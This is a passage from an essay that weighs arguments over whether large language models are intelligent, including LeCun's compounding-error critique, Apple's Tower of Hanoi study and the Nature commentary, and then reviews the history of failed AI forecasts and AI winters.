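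Whether that missing half matters depends on what meaning is. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a phrase's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they have different senses. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that if meaning is only reference, the internal representations of a text-trained model are meaningless unless something connects them indirectly to the world. If meaning also includes sense, the representations can have that kind of meaning. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus argument is most forceful for people who think that only causal contact with the world can give a representation its content. Someone might instead think that a street map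 represents a city because its layout matches the streets, but the same layout might match more than one city, which is a difficulty for that view.

Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained on form alone. Leading systems now also learn from images and from rewards for programs that run correctly, which gives them some contact with things outside text. Nobody has shown that this contact is enough for them to learn meaning, but the argument no longer rules that out.

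### Do small errors add up to certain failure?

LeCun made a more practical argument at a debate at New York University in 2023. Language models are autoregressive: they produce one token at a time and base each new token on everything already written. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent and cannot be undone, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is (1−*e*)^*n*. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that LeCun concluded in his slides that these models are "doomed" and that nobody can make them factual or controllable.

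With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 500 tokens has less than a 1% chance. The table shows how much these chances improve with better models.

| Length of answer | *e* = 1% | *e* = 0.5% | *e* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

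Halving the error rate only doubles the length of answer a model can produce at a given level of reliability. In posts collected on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate, but he says it cannot remove the problem. He proposes finding models that are as fluent but do not work token by token.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet its assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself has called the independence of errors a strong assumption. The assumption that errors are permanent is at least as doubtful. In *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, one contributor points out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct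 it. The chance of error can then fall as well as rise as the text gets longer.

Suppose the error rate is still 1% per step, but a model with a mistake in its work has a 20% chance at each step of finding and fixing it. After many steps, the chance that its work is free of mistakes settles at 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. If the chance of fixing a mistake is 1% per step, the figure settles at 50%, and if mistakes can't be fixed, LeCun's formula applies.

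Outside checks help even when a model never notices its own mistakes. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each of 500 steps, it will need about 150 attempts on average to get every step right in a single run. If a program can check the work after every 100 steps, the model can repeat only the block that failed, and it will need an average of about 14 block attempts in total. Such checks are often available in programming and mathematics. They are much harder to find for a legal opinion, and they come too late if an agent has already deleted a file.

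LeCun's argument therefore explains why some long answers fail, but does not prove that all of them must. Majumdar (2026) develops the idea more carefully in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. He argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, because the available context does not fully determine the right output. Writing token by token lowers this ceiling further, at a rate set by how closely the tokens depend on each other. More context can improve reliability somewhat, but no model can remove the ambiguity in the task itself. People face that limit too, so it does not distinguish them from machines.

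### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun also objects that language models lack a world model that would let them predict the results of actions. This objection would apply even if they never made mistakes. Brown University quotes him as saying that anyone who has such a model "can use that for planning". For example, a person about to pull a tablecloth from under some plates can imagine the result and decide not to. LeCun thinks machines will acquire this ability from video, audio, scientific measurements and other noisy data, rather than from large amounts of text.

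LeCun thinks this needs a different kind of training. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is a finite list, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns to predict a simplified description of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

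In a debate with LeCun, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which the simple rule of leaving as many offspring as possible produced complex creatures. The Decoder reports that he cited studies of the "neural circuits" inside models, which suggest that models develop ways of doing mathematics that nobody programmed. LeCun granted that language models have superhuman knowledge in text form but maintained that they do not understand physical reality.

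One reply is that a world model requires much less than LeCun supposes. In a February 2026 commentary in the journal *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues wrote that it requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. A chatbot can say what would happen to a full glass if someone turned over the tray it stood on. But a system might answer such questions well and still be unable to control a robot's hand, which requires predicting the effects of small movements many times a second.

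GPT-6 Astra provided better evidence in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where it worked out unfamiliar rules by experimenting and used them to plan. This fits LeCun's description of a world model, though the games' worlds were grids of coloured squares with a handful of controls. So it is no longer plausible that language models have no world models at all. LeCun may still be right that text is a poor way to learn about physical objects, and the slow progress of household robots supports this view. That is a reason to doubt that language models can do everything people do, but it does not show that they lack intelligence.

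### The Tower of Hanoi and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of how models behave as a puzzle gets harder but its rules stay the same. They used four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

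On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but neither kind solved any of the hardest ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

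Marcus, in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, wrote that the paper had "all but" destroyed the popular belief that such models can reason reliably. But a child can solve only the small versions of the puzzle. To move *n* discs, you move the top *n*−1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disc, and then move the other *n*−1 on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. The last column of the table shows how often a solver would finish without an error if it knew the procedure perfectly but got one move in a thousand wrong.

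| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

The researchers marked a solution correct only if every move was right. A score that falls to zero could therefore mean that the model does not understand the puzzle, or that it understands the puzzle but cannot carry out thousands of steps without a slip. Such slips are an example of LeCun's compounding error, but they are weak evidence about whether the model can reason, because most people who know the procedure would also lose their place in a thousand moves.

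Alex Lawsen made a related point in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he wrote with Anthropic's Claude and later described as a joke with errors in it. He noted that the length of the models' answers was limited, and that some models had written that they were cutting the list of moves short. When he asked instead for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, models wrote it correctly. He also found that the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, in which several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people.

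The complaint about impossible puzzles is plainly right, but length explains less of the failure than it seems to. The models had room for about 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, a solution for 15 discs would not fit, but one for ten discs would take only about 10,000, and the models' scores had already collapsed by then. The paper's best evidence against the models also comes from River Crossing. Length cannot explain why one model almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a solvable River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. The researchers suggested that the model had seen many Towers of Hanoi in its training text and few river crossings of this kind.

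### New mathematics and the limits of training data

That explanation supports what Marcus has argued for years, that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data but badly on cases far from it. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of this claim because they have no published answers for a model to copy. In his debate with LeCun, Adam Brown cited Olympiad problems that were not in the models' training data. These are a weaker test because they resemble earlier Olympiad problems, thousands of which are online with their solutions.

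Stronger evidence comes from the many open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, several of which language models have helped to solve. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that models have produced correct proofs for some of these problems, but say the proofs do not change their view. They cite mathematicians such as Terence Tao, who think the proofs mainly show an ability to search quickly through known techniques and combine them. They add that some Erdős problems stayed open because few people had worked on them rather than because they were deep.

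Both points are fair, but they no longer defend Marcus's original claim that models fail on new problems. A model that combines known techniques to prove something nobody had proved has succeeded outside its training data, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. Most mathematics published by people also combines known techniques. If sceptics count only wholly new methods, they are claiming instead that models lack a kind of originality that few mathematicians have.

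The sceptics' better answer is that failures go unreported. Suppose a company tries a model on a thousand open problems and publishes five proofs. All five may be correct, but the model would have solved only one problem in 200. To measure the success rate, researchers must choose the problems beforehand, allow the same amount of computation for each and count every failure.

Mathematicians can settle whether a given proof is correct. They can also translate it for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, though a person must still confirm that the translated theorem matches the original. Even critics of the technology now call the isolated Erdős proofs correct. The results announced in the autumn of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, are far more ambitious. If independent mathematicians confirm even a few of the deepest results,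 it will be very hard to maintain that models only search and recombine.

### What researchers said about scaling

Many AI researchers also doubt that present methods will be enough. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them in universities. Of those who answered, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

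The question was about method, although the result is often quoted as if three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that machines could be intelligent. LeCun could tick "very unlikely" and still expect machines to reach human-level intelligence by another route. The wording also doesn't specify whether training a model to reason, or connecting it to tools, counts as scaling up current approaches or as a new approach, so people who expected the same future could have given different answers. The respondents had chosen to take part, so they may not be typical of the field, and they answered before almost all of the mathematical results in dispute. The survey is good evidence that scepticism about scaling was a mainstream view in early 2025, but weaker evidence that the view was correct.

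### Is intelligence the best explanation?

In their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does and directly addressed the arguments based on how language models work. They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. This definition does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no individual has either.

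Chen and colleagues' central argument is that we should judge whether machines understand in the same way we judge whether people do. We infer that other people understand from what they say and do, because understanding is the best explanation of their behaviour, and we never look inside their heads to check. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues consider, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at Olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that leading models had reached the first two, and observed that we credit most people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

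The commentary answers ten objections, some more convincingly than others. It answers the objection that a language model has no body by pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. It answers the objection that models do not set their own goals by arguing that an oracle that gave accurate answers whenever someone asked would still be intelligent. Some readers were unsatisfied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Will Conner thought the oracle example barely addressed the real worry, that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals when its situation changes. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines general intelligence by what people can do, and then calls it human-centred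 bias to include control of a body in the definition.

The answer about learning is weaker still. A child learns a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good as one who reached it in a year. That is true of chess, but we can't infer from it which of them would do better at a new game. Learning a new skill from a few examples is itself a cognitive task that people can do, so by the commentary's own definition a slow learner lacks part of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning, so for him this is the main part.

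In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that thoughtful-looking text cannot prove that language models think, because engineers built them to produce such text. He calls it circular to treat the text as proof, and he is right about conversation. Nobody should be very impressed that a machine trained on human conversation sounds human. His objection is weaker for tasks where success does not depend on how an answer looks. He concedes that code either runs or doesn't, and a proof is likewise either valid or invalid.

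The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the idea that the two sides are offering rival explanations. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) first objects that the commentary defines intelligence by "cognitive" tasks without saying what makes a task cognitive, which is circular if the word just means "requiring intelligence". He then compares language models to stage magicians. However good the show is, we know magicians aren't doing real magic because we know they use sleight of hand. Feser argues that we likewise know a computer only simulates intelligence, because it responds to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning.

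Feser's complaint about the definition is good, but in his analogy he assumes what he needs to prove. We can tell sleight of hand from magic because we know that magic, if it existed, would not need hidden cards. Nobody knows as clearly what intelligence needs. Nerve cells also respond only to physical signals and not to meanings, so the argument would count against brains too. Feser can avoid this objection because he holds that the human intellect is not purely physical, but most of the scientists who doubt that language models are intelligent would not want to accept that view.

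In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes a similar argument without that commitment. He says that people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because we do not fully understand how human minds work but we know that language models work by statistically predicting tokens. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour without adding intelligence. Vannacci allows that AGI may be possible, but says that to establish it we would need behaviour that a system's known mechanism could not fully explain.

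But no computer could pass this test, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, including anything intelligent it might do. Knowing that developers trained a network to predict tokens also does not tell us what it learned in order to predict them. For example, "it predicts the next move" accurately describes the Othello model that Li and colleagues studied, but omits the internal representation of the board that they found in it.

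The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that good answers alone do not prove intelligence. He imagines a table that lists every possible conversation, with a good reply at each point. It would pass any test by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 messages of 100 tokens, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows this but says his example does not require the table to be possible. When we infer that another person understands, we also rely on knowing that the person has a human brain and learned much as we did. We do not have that background knowledge about a language model, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of understanding.

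This is a good reason to demand more evidence from machines than from people. But Maudlin's argument also makes evidence about a model's inner workings relevant, and that evidence can favour either side. The Othello model contained a representation of the board and coped with a quarter of the games being missing, whereas a look-up table contains no such representation and could not have coped.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues provide evidence for the sceptical side. In one comparison, language models and people judged the reliability of the same news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models still gave firm answers, even when the researchers had told them that the evidence was uncertain. This suggests that the models weighed the evidence differently from people,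 even when they reached the same verdicts, though it does not show that the models had no understanding of the sources.

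## Why do past forecasts make experienced researchers doubt new ones?

Researchers who have worked in AI for decades also have doubts because they have heard confident forecasts before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. The chess prediction came true 30 years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

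Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and traced many of them to their original sources. The table lists some of the best known, including forecasts by Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the mathematician I. J. Good.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | When due |
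|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines design better machines, and science advances explosively | 1978 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
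| 1970 | Good | A machine far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | 1984 to 2004 |

Good's estimates moved away from him as he waited. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date slipped by 16 years, from 1978 to 1994.

### Two AI winters

In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. Three years later Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could solve only limited kinds of problem, and funding for neural networks almost disappeared. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very negative report on the field, and the British government stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. Many histories call the following years the first "AI winter", a period when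 disappointment reduces funding, jobs and enthusiasm.

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. One that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. According to Muehlhauser's sources, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But Mitchell (2021) explains in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that the specialists relied on a lot of common sense they never thought to write down, so the programs failed in unfamiliar situations. A second AI winter began at the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in job applications.

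In 1984, near the height of the boom, the sceptical AI researcher Drew McDermott asked a panel of colleagues to suppose that funding collapsed five years later, which he called an "AI winter". Mitchell notes that funding did collapse on that schedule.

The AI winters are better evidence of how investors behave than of whether the methods work. Neural networks lost their funding after 1969, but every leading AI system today is built on them. The same approach worked about 40 years later, with far more data and much faster computers. Anyone who had concluded from the first winter that neural networks would never amount to much would have been wrong, although the conclusion would have seemed right until then.

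### How common was the optimism?

Muehlhauser found that some of the field's founders expected human-level machines within a few years, and that the excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973. He also found that later writers often exaggerated this excitement. Popular histories often give the impression that the whole field shared the founders' expectation.

The worst example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". The article was careless. It misspelled the name of the robot it described, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and said the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

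Muehlhauser also defends Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". In the same passage Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough terrain, some kinds of problem-solving or face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant fully human-level machines. This defence is only partly convincing, because Simon's reason was comparative advantage, the principle that it pays to use machines where their lead over people is greatest. People could keep some jobs even if machines were better at all of them, so this expectation doesn't make Simon's forecast of what machines would be technically able to do any less bold.

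A single quotation can mislead historians about a researcher's views, because the same person may have made both optimistic and sceptical statements. Mitchell quotes Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of information, as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something like a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser, however, counts Shannon among the early sceptics. At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon said that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success" and that recognising patterns might need a new type of computer. In 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

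The earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, gives a better idea of general opinion. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Most of them therefore rejected the founders' timetable, though some of the disappointments had already happened by then. But 59% expected human-level machines by 2022, which was still too early by almost anyone's definition.

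The second boom had little to do with human-level AI. Muehlhauser's sources contained only three forecasts of it published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on estimates of growing computer power, not excitement about expert systems. The collapse of the expert-systems business is therefore weak evidence about whether people can predict AGI. Sceptics who talk of repeated failed promises of AGI are mostly referring to one period and a fairly small group of people.

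### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to replace such anecdotes with numbers in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 statements about the future of AI that two researchers had gathered by searching publications from the 1950s onwards. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when a machine would match human thinking. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single date and tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters.

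The data did not support the joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time for them to benefit from it. The other joke is that AI is always about 20 years away, and the most common prediction, whenever people made it, was indeed 15 to 25 years ahead. That pattern is suspicious because, if forecasters were responding to real progress, the predicted date should stay roughly fixed and the wait should shrink.

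Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had failed. *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reports that the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake caused by a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The data didn't record who was an expert. The column they used described how each person had arrived at the prediction, so it mixed some experts with some non-experts. When AI Impacts separated AI researchers from futurists and others, the groups' predictions looked fairly different. That doesn't mean the experts' dates are more accurate, but the 2012 paper doesn't prove that expertise makes no difference.

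The collection was also a poor sample. AI Impacts later removed unsuitable entries, leaving 65. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who publish forecasts are also unusual. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that surveys, which also reach people who would never publish a forecast, give dates about a decade later than public forecasts do.

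Most of these predictions have not failed yet. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median predicted date is 2030, both before and after the corrections. Some of the early dates were plainly wrong, but at the end of 2026 it is still too early to know whether the typical forecaster was too optimistic.

### Robin Hanson's poll

The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, tried to avoid asking for dates because people tend to be too optimistic about when their own projects will finish. Estimates based on how long similar work has taken are usually better. So in *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked experienced researchers how far their subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. He began at a conference in 2012 and kept adding answers until 2017. He asked people to judge their subfield as they had understood it 20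 years earlier, so that they could not redefine it around whatever had gone well.

The typical answer was 5% to 10%. Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robots grasping objects. In one subfield, solving puzzles with many constraints, machines had already passed people.

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years and keeps the same speed, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ *f* years. That is 200 years at 10% and 400 years at 5%. Subtracting the 20 years already gone leaves 180 to 380 years, so the estimate of a researcher asked in 2012 would imply human-level ability between 2192 and 2392. Hanson concluded more cautiously that AI probably had at least a century to go, and perhaps many centuries.

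He had asked only about 15 people, mostly ones he happened to meet at conferences and talks. Katja Grace (2015) suggested in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that his conversational method might also have encouraged people to agree with him. A larger group gave very different answers when researchers asked them a similar question in 2016. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives the median waits, counted from 2020.

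| Respondents | Number | Implied wait for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's poll | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

More experienced researchers clearly gave longer estimates, though only eight people had the 20 years of experience that Hanson required. Veterans may be wiser, or newcomers may be too impressed by recent work. But the same pattern would appear if most of the progress had been recent, because someone who entered the field in 1996 would be averaging in many slow years that someone who entered in 2012 never saw. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress in their subfield was speeding up.

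The estimate is much shorter if progress is exponential. Suppose the distance covered doubles every five years. A subfield at 5% today would reach 10% in five years, 20% in ten and 80% in twenty, and would cover the whole distance in about 22 years. The straight-line calculation gives 380 years from the same starting point. Hanson asked whether progress was accelerating, and in 2012 people said it was not. But Grace points out that someone who expects steady exponential growth might not think of it as acceleration.

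Assuming the "same speed" is also stranger than it appears, because researchers' computers improved rapidly throughout those 20 years. If computing power grows a thousandfold every 20 years, another 380 years of that growth would multiply it by 10^57. Either the growth will stop long before then, in which case the old rate of progress is of little use for forecasting, or human-level AI needs an absurd amount of computing.

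Some of the answers now look too pessimistic. Cardie's 20% implies human-level language processing in about 2093, yet a language model passed the Turing test in 2025. Mitchell's 5% implies human-level analogy in 2392. A leading model now solves nearly all the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which largely test analogy, though practice on similar puzzles may explain part of that. Dollar's answer still looks reasonable, since robots remain clumsy with ordinary objects. Hanson treated each subfield separately and did not allow for one technique, the large language model, advancing several at once.

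### Testing the sceptics' lists of mistakes

Past failures count against new forecasts only if forecasters are still making the same mistakes. In 2017 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's main AI laboratory and founded the company iRobot, published a list of seven such mistakes in MIT Technology Review:

- People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate its long-run effects.
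- They treat future technology as magic, with no limits that anyone could check.
- They see a machine do one task and assume it has the wider competence of a person who can do it.
- They use words such as "learning" that cover many different abilities.
- They assume that exponential growth will continue.
- They imagine a new machine arriving in a world that is otherwise unchanged, as in a Hollywood film.
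- They expect new technology to spread much faster than it does.

Brooks illustrated the third mistake with a program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who gave that label could also say whether a Frisbee is edible or whether a three-month-old can play. Brooks wrote that such programs had "no chance" of answering these questions. He was right about the programs of 2017, but anyone can now show the photograph to a chatbot and get sensible answers to all his questions. People still make the mistake, as lawyers did when they wrongly trusted a system that could pass the bar exam. But machines can gain the missing competence within a few years, so its absence today is a poor basis for a long-term forecast.

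Brooks's example of exponential growth was the iPod. Its storage at a fixed price doubled almost yearly, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Another ten years of doubling would have produced an iPod with about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had 256. Growth stopped because the device could already hold any reasonable person's music. Brooks thought people were making the same error of extrapolation about deep learning, which he called "an isolated event". That was wrong as a description of what followed, because language models, and then models trained to reason at length, brought large improvements within a decade. However, he had allowed that more such events might occur and said only that no law determined how often. His general warning therefore still holds, but it would have been compatible with almost any later rate of progress.

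Brooks's seventh point has held up best for machines with moving parts. Several carmakers promised self-driving cars for 2020, but LeCun points out that no car yet drives itself in all conditions. Chatbots, however, spread to more than a billion people in a few years. Brooks had explained why software would spread differently. Giving a program to one more user costs almost nothing, while replacing a car or a factory controller is expensive. His argument also concerns only how quickly people will use AI, and a machine could match human intelligence long before such machines were common.

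Mitchell published her own list of four fallacies in 2021. Two affect forecasts directly, and the other two, giving programs misleading names and assuming that intelligence needs no body, affect them only indirectly.

One fallacy Mitchell describes is the idea that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples included descriptions of Deep Blue, the language model GPT-3 and the quiz-playing program Watson as steps to something greater, with the description of Watson coming from IBM, which made it. Deep Blue and Watson led to little further progress. But GPT-3 now looks like a real step, because developing the same technique produced much more capable and more general systems. It is a fallacy to assume that every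 impressive result is a step, but knowing this does not help anyone recognise the results that are.

The other fallacy is the belief that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Mitchell listed making sense of what we see, carrying on a conversation, and walking along a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone among the everyday activities that had proved hardest for machines. Within a few years, machines could carry on a conversation. The physical activities on her list have remained much harder, and household robots still struggle while language models prove theorems. So the fallacy is a good reason to doubt forecasts that include physical work, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts about work done at a computer.

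Mitchell also wrote that the cycle of springs and winters was likely to continue. By late 2026 no new winter had arrived, and the boom she described had grown much larger. Investment could still collapse, but the systems already built would keep their abilities.

### Does building AI qualify someone to predict it?

In their public conversation, Narayanan and Mitchell asked whether AI researchers are the right people to make these predictions. Narayanan gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that radiologists would soon be obsolete. In Narayanan's account, researchers see scores rising on a benchmark that measures one small part of a job and assume the trend will continue until the machine replaces the worker. They don't consider the many other parts of the job, which may be trivial for a person and hard for a machine. Narayanan thinks people in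 a profession usually know the limits of AI in their field much better than AI researchers do.

The essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* also gives a historical explanation. Neural network researchers were told for decades what their method could never do, and then proved the sceptics wrong. They came to expect any new objection to fail too, even when it came from a doctor or a social worker describing the job itself. The essay concedes that specialist knowledge has sometimes been less useful than people expected. In speech recognition, for example, there was a saying that the system improved every time someone fired a linguist.

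The strongest historical case for listening to outsiders comes from the 1961 panel discussion, where John Pierce's caution proved wiser than the confidence of AI's founders. Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, admitted he was no expert on computers and gave a cautious account of what they could do. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", told him his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the time, the IBM 704, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?"

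Still, Narayanan's argument is about predicting the end of a job, which requires knowing both what the job involves and what AI will be able to do. Radiologists know their work, but most of them have no idea what next year's model will be able to do, and AI developers know more about that. Forecasts of AGI need both kinds of knowledge if they define it by economically valuable work, but knowing how a particular job works matters much less if they define it by performance on intellectual tasks.

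### Assumptions that no experiment can settle

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that technical knowledge cannot settle the dispute. They read the main writers on both sides, from those who predict runaway technological growth to economists who expect little change, and found that these writers disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we could recognise it; how far into the past and future a forecaster should look; and whether technology will keep accelerating, grow steadily or stall.

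People have given confident answers to the third question for a long time. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal production to predict that progress would become a "straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that technology as a whole grows exponentially, because a new invention takes over whenever an old one levels off. The forecaster Theodore Modis, his long-standing critic, thinks growth under competition always follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then flattening. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90% and is still rising. Modis had presented the figure as illustrative rather than scientific, but neither his curve nor Kurzweil's is a law of nature.

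Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AGI soon have the heavier burden of proof, since they must show that machine intelligence is possible, that long historical patterns will hold and that growth will remain exponential. Their argument applies better to longer-range forecasts. It holds for Kurzweil, whose forecasts extend to the whole universe. But someone like Hassabis, who expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, only needs progress to continue for about three years, which might happen even if all technology stagnated afterwards. Evidence can also change people's minds about the near future without changing their view of history. Karpathy, for example, gave up writing most of his own code because agents had improved.

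### Do the same objections apply to sceptics?

LeCun and Brooks build AI systems, but knowing how to make a robot or a vision system does not qualify them to say what language models will fail to do. Hanson's respondents were experienced specialists, and some of their estimates look far too slow. Brooks quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong, and adds that he should probably be wary of it himself.

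Early sceptics also made bad arguments. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube claimed that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel ruled out machine intelligence, but Muehlhauser could find no answer in his book to the obvious reply that brains are intelligent despite the theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much better. Muehlhauser judged his 1965 critique of the field largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the 1960s. He was right about those methods, but later machines have done a great deal to undermine the claim if it is read as covering all digital computers.

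Sceptics' record looks better than it is. Someone who had predicted every year since 1957 that AGI wouldn't arrive that year would have been right about 70 times without knowing anything about AI. They would also be just as confident in the year before AGI arrived. Sceptics earn credit by predicting what machines will still be unable to do by a particular date, especially when other people expect the machines to succeed.

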